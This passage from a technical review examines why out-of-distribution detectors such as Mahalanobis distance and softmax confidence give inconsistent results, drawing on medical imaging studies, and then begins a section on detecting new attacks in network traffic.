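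In the published reviews, one senior reviewer recommended adding a comparison with established OOD detectors from outside the vision-language field, since much of the task is not specific to vision-language models. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a hospital that already has a conventional classifier with a Mahalanobis detector would gain anything by switching.

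## Why do a detector's results fail to carry over?

A detector's results fail to carry over because the primary model's uncertainty and distance in its feature space are only indirect measures of whether an input is OOD. How well either measure works depends on the kind of shift, the task the primary model learned, and the layer from which the detector takes its features. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) compared methods on a standard vision task and then on a medical benchmark, and reported that the performance of some methods varied drastically between detection tasks.

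### Doubt, distance and being OOD

In their simplest example of this mismatch, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and then tested it on pictures of dogs. The classifier was 95% accurate on its own three classes. It could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The same argument applies to a classifier of network traffic, which also needs to learn only what separates its own classes.

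Confidence scores fail on the same kind of example. When a small network trained on cars and trucks was shown dogs, it labelled them as trucks, with as much confidence as it had for real trucks.

A confidence-based detector can also wrongly flag an ordinary input because the model is rightly unsure about it. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, any of which could be the correct label. When Li and colleagues tested how well confidence-based detectors could separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet-1K, the AUROC was only about 60%. With the threshold on maximum softmax probability set to accept 95% of ordinary photographs, the detector missed 66.5% of OOD images on average across 14 models and three OOD datasets.

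Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) found similar evidence in medical images. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, they trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. They used 478 images that contained these artefacts as OOD images. They removed each artefact by hand, filling the gap with pixels from the same image, and ran the classifier on both versions. In some cases the classifier was highly confident because of the artefact. They suggest that a ruler can resemble a pattern the classifier has learned to associate with a diagnosis.

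They also measured how well each score separated correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. AUROC in per cent, for a ResNet-18 network:

| Score | Skin: finding rulers | Skin: finding errors | Breast: finding annotations | Breast: finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 49.3 | 64.0 | 55.8 | 66.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.9 | 62.1 | 77.1 | 52.7 |

Mahalanobis distance is much better at finding the artefacts, and the softmax score is better at finding wrong diagnoses, though only by two points on the skin images. This is roughly what Li and colleagues' argument predicts. Two studies can therefore rank the same detectors in opposite orders if one tests how well they find artefacts and the other tests how well they find wrong diagnoses.

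### Useful features and irrelevant ones

A feature-based detector might fail because the features don't contain the information it needs, or because it uses them badly. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both in-distribution and OOD images, and tested it on other images from the same datasets. A real detector couldn't train on images from the OOD dataset it will be tested on, so the oracle's AUROC estimates the best that any feature-based detector could do.

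On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. For the largest model in the study, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which seems too strong because their oracle is linear and uses only the second-to-last layer. A more flexible classifier, or one that used earlier layers as MDSEns does in OpenMIBOOD, might separate the images better.

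The existing detectors fell well short of the oracle, and much of this second gap comes from irrelevant features. For example, suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and an OOD input differs from ordinary inputs by 3 units in just one of them. Mahalanobis distance computed from that feature alone has an AUROC of about 97%. When all 100 features are used, the squared distance of an ordinary input averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14. The 3-unit difference adds only 9 to this average, so the AUROC falls to about 67%.

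Li and colleagues measured the loss on real networks. They pooled the features of the in-distribution and OOD images, found the directions in which the pooled features varied most, and kept between 32 and 256 of them, choosing the number that gave Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average over four ImageNet classifiers. For the two vision transformers among them, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. The features already contained most of the necessary information, but the original distance calculation obscured it.

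But this selection needs examples of the OOD images, and it did not transfer. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it much worse for textures and for iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures. This explains much of why rankings change between benchmarks. Every feature-based detector weights some directions more than others, and weights that suit one kind of OOD input may be wrong for another.

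### Mahalanobis distance in two dimensions

Mahalanobis distance sets these weights by a fixed rule, from the variance of the training features alone. Take a network with two independent features, with variances of 4 and 0.25, and measure displacements from the class mean. An input displaced by 2 along the first axis and an input displaced by 1 along the second have squared distances of

$$\frac{2^2}{4} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1^2}{0.25} = 4.$$

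The first input is twice as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but its score is only a quarter as large. If the features are normally distributed, 61% of ordinary inputs score above 1 and 14% score above 4, so neither input is very unusual. A threshold of about 6 would let 95% of ordinary inputs pass. An input reaches that threshold 4.9 units from the mean along the first axis, but only 1.2 units from it along the second.

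This rule helps when a shift moves inputs in directions where the training data hardly varies, and hurts when the shift moves them in directions where the training data also varies a lot. Li and colleagues found a case of the second kind when they gradually replaced the covariance matrix of ImageNet features with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. The model described the training features less and less accurately, yet its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. With the identity matrix, the two inputs above would score 4 and 1, reversing their order.

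### Red ink and black ink

The same weighting may explain an odd result on medical images. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested whether detectors would flag photographs with ink marks or charts. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, even though the lesions are reddish brown on average and red ink might therefore seem harder to detect.

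The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often fail to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the game. The study covers 40 detection methods in 3,795 settings on seven benchmarks of skin photographs, chest X-rays and industrial parts. On the real skin artefacts, the AUROC of feature-based methods was 7.1 points lower on average when the artefact's colour was unlike the lesion's than when it was similar. The drop for confidence-based methods was 1.5 points.

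The AUROCs below, in per cent, are for Mahalanobis distance with a ResNet-18 network. The red-ink figure is calculated from the average drop the paper reports.

| Artefact | Colours like the lesion | Colours unlike the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Ink | about 77 | 63.6 |
| Colour charts | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Colour charts, recoloured | 96.1 | 93.8 |

The gap is about 13 points for ink when green, purple and black are pooled, and just over 1 point for the charts. The comparison of red with black ink therefore shows the effect at its largest, and it rests on only 22 photographs with red ink alone, against 839 with black ink alone. Anthony and colleagues averaged over 25 trained models, but they used the same 22 photographs for every model. With so few photographs, the AUROC has a standard error of roughly 6 points, which training more models cannot reduce.

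Photographs with red charts might differ from the others in more than chart colour, for instance by coming from a different clinic. To control for this, Anthony and colleagues changed red, orange and yellow charts to black, and changed green, blue, black and grey charts to the average colour of a lesion, while keeping the texture. Lesion-coloured charts were still easier to detect, so the colour itself matters. They recoloured only the charts, so the much larger gap for ink has no such control.

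Their chest X-ray experiment is more convincing because it changed what the model learned. They trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright region, and tested a Mahalanobis detector on X-rays with a small square added. The detector's AUROC fell by 6.3% on average as the square went from very bright to very dark. They then darkened the heart in every training image to a third of its brightness and trained new classifiers. With these classifiers, dark squares were easier to detect, and the AUROC fell by 4.3% as the square went from dark to bright.

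The evidence from industrial parts is weaker. The metal-nut benchmark has 16 OOD images of nuts marked with blue or black ink. The two colours are almost equally far from the colour of the metal, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about which one counts as similar.

To find the cause, Anthony and colleagues measured how well each main direction of variation in the skin classifier's features, on its own, separated artefacts with lesion-like colours from the rest. Directions with higher variance tended to separate the colours better, with a rank correlation of 0.47. A change of colour therefore acts rather like a shift along the first axis in the example above, where a large shift adds little to the score. Removing the most colour-sensitive directions also narrowed the gap for several feature-based methods, which supports this account.

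This account explains why the large colour difference of black ink has little effect on the score, but not why red ink scores higher. To score higher, red ink presumably also has to move the features further in directions where the training data varies less.

The missed artefacts matter because the classifier's accuracy dropped by about 20 points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. A developer also cannot rely on the usual assumption that inputs become easier to detect as they look less like the training data.

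### The task of the primary model

If the primary model's task shapes its features, training a model for a different task on the same images should change which shifts a detector can find. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested this with ultrasound images of fetuses in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. Their primary model identified whether an image showed the abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest. They trained three other kinds of classifier on the same images, to predict the scanner model, the image format and the mother's body-mass-index group. They trained all four kinds with eight ways of measuring uncertainty and five random seeds for each, which produced 160 models.

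The study tested two kinds of shift. In the first, the images showed the same four body parts but came from another site with similar scanners, or from African clinics with less advanced ones. Detectors built on the scanner classifier performed best for almost every uncertainty measure. In the second, the images showed other body parts. When these images came from the original dataset, detectors built on the body-part classifier performed best by far.

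When images of other body parts came from the second site, the scanner classifier again performed slightly better. Wong and colleagues suspect that some of these images came from different probes or protocols, which would give the scanner classifier something besides the anatomy to recognise. OpenMIBOOD's stroke scans pose the same problem because they also differ from the training scans in both content and origin.

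Wong and colleagues tested whether attaching a scanner classifier to a hospital's diagnostic model would help. They let a body-part classifier abstain on the inputs with the highest uncertainty and measured its accuracy on the rest. The body-part classifier's own uncertainty generally gave better results than the scanner classifier's. Many images from an unfamiliar scanner are still easy to classify, so abstaining on them discards correct answers.

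The primary model's training procedure also affects a detector's results, even when the task and data stay the same. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xiong et al., 2025) examined the pretrained image classifiers in torchvision, a widely used software library. The later versions are more accurate but considerably worse for OOD detection. Xiong and colleagues trace the decline to some of the ways the newer training procedures alter the training images. A hospital that upgrades to a more accurate primary model could therefore make its OOD detection worse, even if it leaves the detector unchanged.

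### The layer where the detector measures

A feature-based detector's results also depend on where in the network it takes its features. Most studies use the last hidden layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, measured Mahalanobis distance after every operation in a network trained on chest X-rays.

They began with artificial artefacts. Grey squares were easiest to detect in the earlier layers and hard to detect at the last hidden layer, while white rings were easiest to detect at a different depth. They also combined the distances from several layers, using weights fitted to one artefact. The best weights for squares made rings harder to detect, and vice versa. Li and colleagues found the same failure to transfer for directions within a single layer.

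They then used real differences. They trained classifiers to recognise fluid around the lungs, using X-rays with no medical devices in view, and tested detectors on X-rays showing pacemakers. In a second test, they trained only on men and treated X-rays of women as OOD. AUROC in per cent, for a ResNet-18 network:

| OOD X-rays | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | Mahalanobis, best layer |
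|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers | 58.4 | 57.1 | 75.1 (after operation 51) |
| Women | 57.0 | 55.6 | 72.2 (after operation 44) |

Mahalanobis distance does slightly worse than the softmax score at the customary layer but far better at the best layer. Two studies with the same images and the same network could therefore rank these methods in opposite orders if they measured at different layers. The figures for the best layer are upper limits, since the team needed the OOD images to find that layer.

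The colour effect also depends on the layer. Anthony and colleagues found that red ink was easier to detect than purple or black at most layers of their skin classifier, but at some layers the advantage disappeared. They also chose the best setting separately for each type of artefact. A working detector has to use one setting for everything, so its gap in performance between colours could be larger or smaller than the published one.

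### Is there really no easy fix?

Li and colleagues conclude that the mismatch has no easy fix. Their case is clearest in terms of probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ is OOD are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})},$$

where ID stands for in-distribution. A detector built only from training data can at best estimate the denominator. They illustrate this with one-dimensional data in which ordinary inputs have a normal distribution around 0 and OOD inputs have one around 2, both with variance 1. The ratio is then $e^{2x-2}$. An input at −3 is rare among ordinary inputs, so a distance or density score would flag it. But the ratio there is about 0.0003, because such an input is far rarer still among OOD inputs. An input at 2 is closer to the ordinary mean, and its ratio is 7.4.

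If the OOD inputs were centred on −2 instead, the input at −3 would be the suspicious one. The right score depends on what the OOD inputs are like, whether or not the detector uses a classifier. In Li and colleagues' own tests of density models and image generators, results also varied from one OOD dataset to another. So the objection applies to detecting unspecified inputs in general, and replacing the classifier would not remove it.

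The changes that do help, such as broad pre-training, all supply some information about the numerator. With the softmax score and a threshold that lets 95% of ordinary photographs pass, a ResNet-18 missed 83% of ImageNet-OOD, while the largest pre-trained model missed 56%, which is better but still poor. Some other models improved a great deal because their pre-training data included ImageNet-21K, the collection ImageNet-OOD was drawn from.

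Outlier Exposure also improved detection in most of Li and colleagues' tests with unseen classes, though not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. But it reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered or re-collected images of the classes it was trained on. For a hospital with several scanners, that loss could outweigh the improvement in detection.

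A third option is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as OOD, because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

"No easy fix" is therefore fair when nobody can say what the OOD inputs will look like, as with an unknown disease, but too pessimistic when a hospital can list the likely problems and collect examples. Cao and colleagues used just three groups of examples to train a logistic regression to reject images unrelated to the task, and it worked on other groups too.

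Some failures come from a mistake in the benchmark rather than from the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces one especially bad result to a widely used benchmark whose OOD set included a class that the model had seen in training. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper still supports Li and colleagues, because it reports a similar gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors on another set of benchmarks.

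## Which changes improve detection on medical images?

Two kinds of change have improved detection on medical images. One stops the detector from measuring distance along feature directions that carry irrelevant variation. The other trains it on a few examples of the OOD images it is likely to receive. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that researchers assembled from existing image collections. The most informative test at an outside hospital used liver scans, but one of its two groups contained very few of them.

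### Deleting the directions that carry colour

In the skin-lesion classifiers described earlier, colour tended to lie along directions that Mahalanobis distance gives little weight. Anthony and colleagues tried deleting the directions most sensitive to colour.

They first ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, on the features of the training images. They then took photographs with colour charts and projected their features onto each direction $v_k$ in turn. If $A_k$ is the AUROC with which that single direction separates lesion-coloured charts from the other charts, its colour sensitivity is

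$$I_k = \max(A_k, \, 1 - A_k).$$

A value of 0.5 means the direction does not separate the two colour groups at all. They put the five directions with the highest values into a matrix $U$, which spans what they call the nuisance subspace, and removed that part of every feature vector $f$:

$$f_\perp = (I - UU^\top) f.$$

The detector then works on $f_\perp$ as usual.

Discarding information can improve detection. In the earlier example, two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and an input lies 2 from the mean along the first axis and 1 along the second. Its squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5. If the features are normally distributed, a threshold that passes 95% of ordinary inputs is 5.99, so the detector accepts the input. Removing the first axis lowers the squared distance to 4 but lowers the threshold to 3.84, so the detector flags the input. This helps only because the input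 also differs from the mean along the second axis.

The team chose the directions using colour charts and tested the result on ink. AUROC in per cent, for a ResNet-18 network:

| Detector | Ink like the lesion: before | After | Ink unlike the lesion: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 77.5 | 63.6 | 75.8 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 77.4 | 77.6 | 63.7 | 75.3 |
| FeatureNorm | 75.1 | 75.3 | 52.9 | 74.5 |
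| NAN | 75.6 | 75.3 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| XOOD-M | 80.8 | 68.5 | 63.9 | 61.0 |

FeatureNorm and NAN both score an image by the size of its activations. For the first four detectors, the gap between the colours almost closes because the harder colours become easier to detect. XOOD-M, which uses extreme activation values, gets worse on both. On colour charts, it drops from 88.5% to 61.2% for lesion-like colours, so a developer cannot assume the projection will help any given detector.

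It is encouraging that the directions transferred from charts to ink, because the directions that Li and colleagues selected did not transfer between OOD datasets. But the two artefacts are similar, since both come from the same public collection of skin photographs and colour is the nuisance in both. A hospital would also need OOD photographs already sorted by colour, and would have to know that colour was the problem.

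The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance for ink unlike the lesion depended strongly on the number of deleted directions. It was 67.0% with two, 75.8% with five, 59.4% with ten, and 47.0% with twenty, which is worse than chance. The figures for five directions match the published results on ink, so the team seems to have chosen that number using the test photographs. The gain could be smaller on new data, where nobody knows the best number in advance. The projection added little computing time, about two milliseconds per image to the twelve that the Mahalanobis detector needs.

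### Varying the colours during training

A developer could instead train the classifier to rely less on colour. Colour jitter does this by randomly changing the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. Anthony and colleagues tried light jitter (strength 0.2) and heavy jitter (strength 0.8). They conclude that neither reliably narrows the gap between colours. Heavy jitter also lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 points.

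That verdict depends on judging the method by the gap. Light jitter lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by 8.6 points for ink that resembles the lesion and by 7.3 points for other ink. The gap between the two stayed about as wide. On a vision transformer, the gains were 5.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. For someone who wants to find ink of either kind, this looks like a better result than the paper's conclusion suggests.

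It applies only to feature-based detectors, though. With the ResNet-18, light colour jitter lowered the AUROC for lesion-coloured ink for all 13 confidence-based methods, by 6.3 points for the maximum softmax probability. Few photographs contain such ink, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the choice of photographs cannot easily explain a drop for all 13, since most feature-based methods improved on the same photographs. A team that retrains its classifier with colour jitter therefore has to re-test its detector.

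### Fewer dimensions for models that outline organs

The primary models so far have produced one answer per image, but a segmentation model labels every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) to outline an organ or a tumour. Its internal representation of a scan is far larger than a classifier's, which makes Mahalanobis distance hard to compute. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2024) studied models that outline the liver for radiotherapy. For one of them, inverting the covariance matrix took 2.6 hours and storing the result took 75.5 gigabytes. The resulting detector had an AUROC of 48%.

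They tried three ways to reduce the number of feature dimensions before measuring distance. PCA kept between 2 and 256 directions. UMAP compressed the data in a way designed to keep neighbouring points together. Average pooling replaced blocks of adjacent feature values with their mean. They also tried the nearest-neighbour detector in place of Mahalanobis distance.

Their definition of OOD is unusual. They count a scan as OOD if the model outlines it badly, as measured by the Dice coefficient. For a predicted region $A$ and a clinician's region $B$,

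$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

so two outlines of 1,000 voxels that share 900 of them have a Dice coefficient of 0.90. For three of the four models below, a scan with a Dice coefficient under 0.95 was OOD. For the other, only one scan reached 0.95, so the team lowered the limit to 0.80. Swin UNETR and nnU-net are two widely used designs for segmentation networks. AUROC in per cent, with the best setting for each method:

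| Model and test hospital | OOD scans | Mahalanobis, all features | Mahalanobis, reduced | Nearest neighbours | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin UNETR, MRI, MD Anderson | 14 of 27 | 48 | 93 | 94 | 96 |
| Swin UNETR, MRI, Houston Methodist | 7 of 352 | 53 | 85 | 87 | 57 |
| nnU-net, MRI, Houston Methodist | 349 of 352 | 69 | 96 | 98 | 45 |
| nnU-net, CT, mostly MD Anderson | 22 of 248 | 41 | 68 | 65 | 72 |

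Reducing the features improves detection with Mahalanobis distance for every model, but the result does not always beat the maximum softmax probability. The two feature-based methods do far better than the softmax score on scans from Houston Methodist, which supplied none of the training scans. The softmax score does slightly better on the other two test sets. One of these, the MD Anderson MRI scans, also came from outside the model's training data, which was entirely public, so feature-based methods are not always better on scans from a new hospital.

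The Houston results are the closest thing here to external validation, but they depend on very few cases. In the third row of the table, only three scans count as in-distribution, so each determines a third of the AUROC. The label is also debatable. The test treats 349 of the 352 outlines from that row's model as failures, although the model's average Dice coefficient was 0.90 and Woodland and colleagues consider 0.80 acceptable for clinical use.

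The second row uses the more lenient limit and has seven failures. With so few failures, an AUROC of 85% has a standard error of about 9 points. The lead over the softmax score is still credible, but the error is far too large to separate 85% from 87%. To catch all seven failures, the reduced Mahalanobis detector would have to flag 34% of the well-outlined scans, about 117. Its scores correlated with the Dice coefficient at only −0.14 at Houston, compared with −0.74 for the first model at MD Anderson.

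Woodland and colleagues also chose the settings on the test scans. The best number of PCA directions was 256 for one model, 32 for two others and 8 for the fourth, so a hospital could not copy the number from the paper. They recommend choosing the number on separate validation data.

The best number of neighbours was often 256, the largest value tested. For the first model, which had 337 training scans, the 256th nearest is farther away than three quarters of them. At that setting, the method measures roughly how far a new scan lies from most of the training data, rather than whether it is close to a few training scans. It may do better than Mahalanobis distance on unreduced features mainly because it does not need to estimate a huge covariance matrix.

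Two methods that change the primary model also did well on the 27 scans from MD Anderson. One averages the outlines from five separately trained networks and uses their disagreement as the score. It reached an AUROC of 96%. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network five times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outlines vary. It separated good outlines from bad ones perfectly. Woodland and colleagues did not test either method on the Houston scans.

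### When the training data cannot leave its owner

Woodland and colleagues warn that a nearest-neighbour detector raises privacy concerns because it stores training features. A developer who sells a model to many hospitals usually cannot ship patient data with it, even in compressed form.

*DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare a new image with the training data without moving either one. The method trains a classifier to tell the new image from the training images. The classifier learns this faster when the new image is unusual, so the speed of learning can serve as the OOD score. The hospital trains on its image and the developer on the training data, and they exchange only the classifier's parameters. A refined version compares the new image only with training images of the class that the primary model predicted for it.

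The method compared well with existing detectors on skin photographs, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and tissue slides. However, it requires a new round of training for each image, and the developer's computers must be available throughout. This may be acceptable for a scan that a radiologist will read the next day, but less so in an emergency department. Exchanging parameters also doesn't fully guarantee privacy, since parameters fitted to a single image can reveal something about it.

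### Estimating density with normalising flows

If the training features do not form elliptical clouds, a developer can also try to learn their actual shape. A normalising flow is a network $g$ that warps feature vectors, reversibly, until they follow a standard normal distribution. Because the warping is reversible, the density of the original features follows from the change-of-variables formula:

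$$\log p(f) = \log p_Z(g(f)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial g(f)}{\partial f} \right|.$$

Here $p_Z$ is the standard normal density, and the second term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around $f$. A low value of $\log p(f)$ marks an input as abnormal. The method is post-hoc because it uses only the features of a trained classifier.

Anthony and colleagues tested a flow called RealNVP on skin photographs. They whitened the features from one layer, removing correlations and giving every direction the same variance, then trained a separate flow with six warping layers for each class. Like Mahalanobis distance, the flow was significantly worse at detecting ink whose colour differed from the lesion's.

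The whitening may explain why. In whitened coordinates, distance from the class mean is the Mahalanobis distance, so a flow that left the whitened features unchanged would rank images exactly as Mahalanobis distance does for that class. The flow therefore starts with the same discount on high-variance directions and has to learn any correction from ordinary images that contain no ink. Flows were also erratic in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' tests on hospital records, so a more flexible density model does not by itself fix the simpler one's problems.

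### Rare diseases and unequal classes

Medical datasets usually contain many examples of a few common conditions and few examples of each of the many rare ones. In a simple model of this long tail, the share of the $k$-th most common class is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and ten classes, the most common class has ten times as many images as the rarest. Classifiers learn poor representations of rare classes, so a detector may flag a known but rare disease as OOD, or accept an unknown disease because it looks like a rare known one.

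Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, change the training of the primary model to address this. Feature vectors tend to be longer for common classes, which favours those classes whenever a classifier uses length. Their method scales every feature vector $x$ to length one, so only its direction counts. Earlier classifiers of this kind represent each class $c$ by a mean direction $\mu_c$ and compute

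$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{\kappa \mu_c^\top x}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa \mu_j^\top x}},$$

where $\kappa$ controls how tightly the images cluster around the mean directions. With two classes, $\kappa = 10$, and similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, the first class has a probability of 95%. This formula can only draw straight boundaries between classes. MARVEL derives its logits differently from the same underlying distribution, the von Mises–Fisher distribution, so that the boundaries can curve.

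The method trains three such classifiers, called experts. One assumes that common classes dominate, one that all classes are equally frequent, and one that rare classes dominate. A fourth expert only separates ordinary images from an auxiliary set of outliers. Outlier Exposure instead trains the classifier itself to do this.

Anudeep and Sundaresan tested MARVEL on a benchmark they designed themselves, with OOD images that included unseen classes, corrupted images and everyday photographs. They report that it reduced FPR@95 relative to earlier methods by an average of 8.45% on retinal photographs, 13.02% on skin lesions and 36.90% on colorectal tissue. MARVEL replaces the classifier, so a hospital could not add it to one it already uses, as it could with a post-hoc detector.

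### Looking around the predicted tumour

A segmentation model for lung tumours will often outline a region even in a scan that contains no lung tumour. RF-Deep, which Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) describe in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, uses these false outlines to detect out-of-distribution scans. It examines the outlined region and tests whether the surroundings look like those of a lung tumour.

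The segmentation model outlines suspected tumours in a CT scan. The method then cuts out four cubes, 12.8 cm on each side, at random offsets around the outlined region. The model's encoder turns each cube into 1,488 numbers, drawn from five stages of the network and averaged over the cube's volume. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, classifies each cube as ordinary or OOD. The scan's score is the average over the cubes. The forest learns from labelled examples of both kinds, so training it requires some OOD scans.

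The in-distribution test scans came from 140 people with lung cancer, from a different collection than the one used to train the segmentation model. As near-OOD data, the study used chest CTs showing pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, and chest CTs from patients who had tested negative for COVID-19. The far-OOD scans showed kidney cancer or a healthy abdomen. AUROC in per cent:

| Detector | Embolism | COVID-negative | Kidney cancer | Healthy abdomen |
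|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.6 | 86.6 | 95.7 | 94.6 |
| Largest logit | 88.8 | 89.3 | 95.9 | 93.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 87.3 | 84.5 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Forest on hand-designed features | 88.7 | 91.3 | 96.2 | 96.1 |
| RF-Deep | 95.8 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RF-Deep, tested OOD type withheld | 91.2 | 91.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

The Mahalanobis detector used the same encoder features as RF-Deep but no OOD examples. When Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan gave those features and the OOD examples to a linear classifier, it reached 92.8% on embolism and 92.4% on COVID-negative scans. So on the near-OOD scans, most of the improvement over Mahalanobis distance comes from the OOD examples, and a smaller part from the forest. With only 20 ordinary and 20 OOD scans, the average AUROC over the four datasets was above 90%.

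The last row of the table better indicates how RF-Deep would perform on unknown diseases, because the forest was trained on the other three OOD datasets and not on the one used for testing. In that row, RF-Deep's lead over the largest logit shrinks to about two points on both near-OOD datasets. At a threshold that accepts 95% of lung cancer scans, RF-Deep misses 43.2% of the COVID-negative scans, compared with 41.6% for the largest logit. Adding random regions away from the tumour to the training examples lowered RF-Deep's miss rate to 34.2%.

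The origin of the scans may also partly explain the figures in the row above it. The forest was trained and tested on OOD scans from the same collections, which differ from the lung cancer collections in hospitals and protocols as well as in disease. Features from the first two transformer stages of the encoder were especially useful for near-OOD scans. As with the stroke scans in OpenMIBOOD, the forest could therefore be separating scans by collection rather than by disease. Testing on embolism scans from the hospital that supplied the lung cancer scans would help settle this.

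RF-Deep also has nothing to examine when the segmentation model outlines no tumour, which happened in about 10% of the OOD scans. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan suggest treating an empty outline as a warning. This is reasonable if every patient sent for outlining has a confirmed tumour, as in radiotherapy planning, but not if the model also screens healthy people.

### Do simpler checks do as well?

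For some shifts, simple checks perform almost as well as more elaborate methods. The forest on hand-designed features in the table above used the same OOD examples as RF-Deep, but replaced the network's features with 293 standard measurements of the outlined region, such as its shape and texture. It is 7 points behind RF-Deep on embolism but only 2 points behind on COVID-negative scans. On the COVID-negative scans, the two methods' confidence intervals overlap (89.9% to 96.0% for RF-Deep and 87.1% to 94.4% for the hand-designed features), although Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan write that RF-Deep's intervals do not overlap with those of any other method.

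An even simpler check does not use the primary model. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, counted how many voxels of a scan fall into each band of brightness. They compressed this histogram with PCA and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the histograms of the training scans. On tests modelled on shifts that occur in clinics, the histogram method had an average FPR@95 of 0.25, compared with 0.31 for the best existing method designed for segmentation and 0.59 for the best general-purpose method. They built both the tests and the histogram method, but they offer the method as a baseline for others to beat and describe the existing detectors' performance as unacceptable.

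A histogram might separate lung scans from the kidney and abdomen scans about as well as RF-Deep does, because CT brightness has a fixed physical scale and a chest scan contains far more air than an abdominal one. Neither Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan nor Woodland and colleagues compared their detectors with a whole-scan histogram, so it is unclear how much their detectors improve on one.

Some shifts can be detected without looking at the image. As Anthony and colleagues point out, a scan's metadata often records a new scanner or site, but not ink on the skin. Checking the metadata could also catch some of the routing errors that send an abdominal scan to a lung model, if the recorded body part is correct.

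Neither check would help much in detecting an unfamiliar disease in images from a familiar scanner. A tumour three centimetres across fills about 14 cubic centimetres of a chest scan that covers tens of litres, so it barely changes the histogram. It also doesn't change the scanner's entry in the metadata.

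## Can detectors recognise new attacks in network traffic?

Detectors can recognise many of the attacks that researchers withhold from training, but the share of an attack's traffic they detect ranges from almost none to all. The highest detection rates come with many false alarms or come from tests on only a few types of attack. Detectors also flag harmless traffic from unfamiliar networks, much as some of the medical detectors reacted to scans from an unfamiliar source.

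### Why a new attack can look ordinary

Data crosses a network in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and delivery instructions, and usually a payload, which holds the content. A flow is the set of packets that make up one exchange between two devices. Software groups packets into flows by protocol and by the address and port at each end. A port is a number that identifies a program on a device. The software then reduces each flow to a row of statistics, the kind of input that Corsini and Yang's classifiers take.

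Flow records are compact and remain useful when the payload is encrypted. But their values aren't final until the exchange ends, so a detector that relies on the final values raises its alarm late. A model that reads single packets can react during an attack, but it has far more data to process, and encryption hides much of the content.

A new attack may look like ordinary traffic, whereas a photograph of an unfamiliar kind of object usually looks different from the training photographs. Someone who logs in with a stolen password sends much the same packets as the password's owner. Malware that fetches its instructions from a web server can produce a flow with the same duration and size as a visit to a web page. Harmless traffic can also look very unusual, for example on the day an office installs new backup software.

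Corsini and Yang describe four situations that a deployed classifier may meet. In the first, new traffic resembles the training data and the classifier works as intended. In the second, familiar traffic drifts, which does harm only if it crosses the classifier's decision boundary. In the third, a new attack falls far from all the training data, and a detector has a good chance of catching it. In the fourth, an attacker designs a new attack to fall among records of another class, which Corsini and Yang consider extremely difficult to detect using only the classifier and its training data.

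### Six detectors and eight withheld attacks

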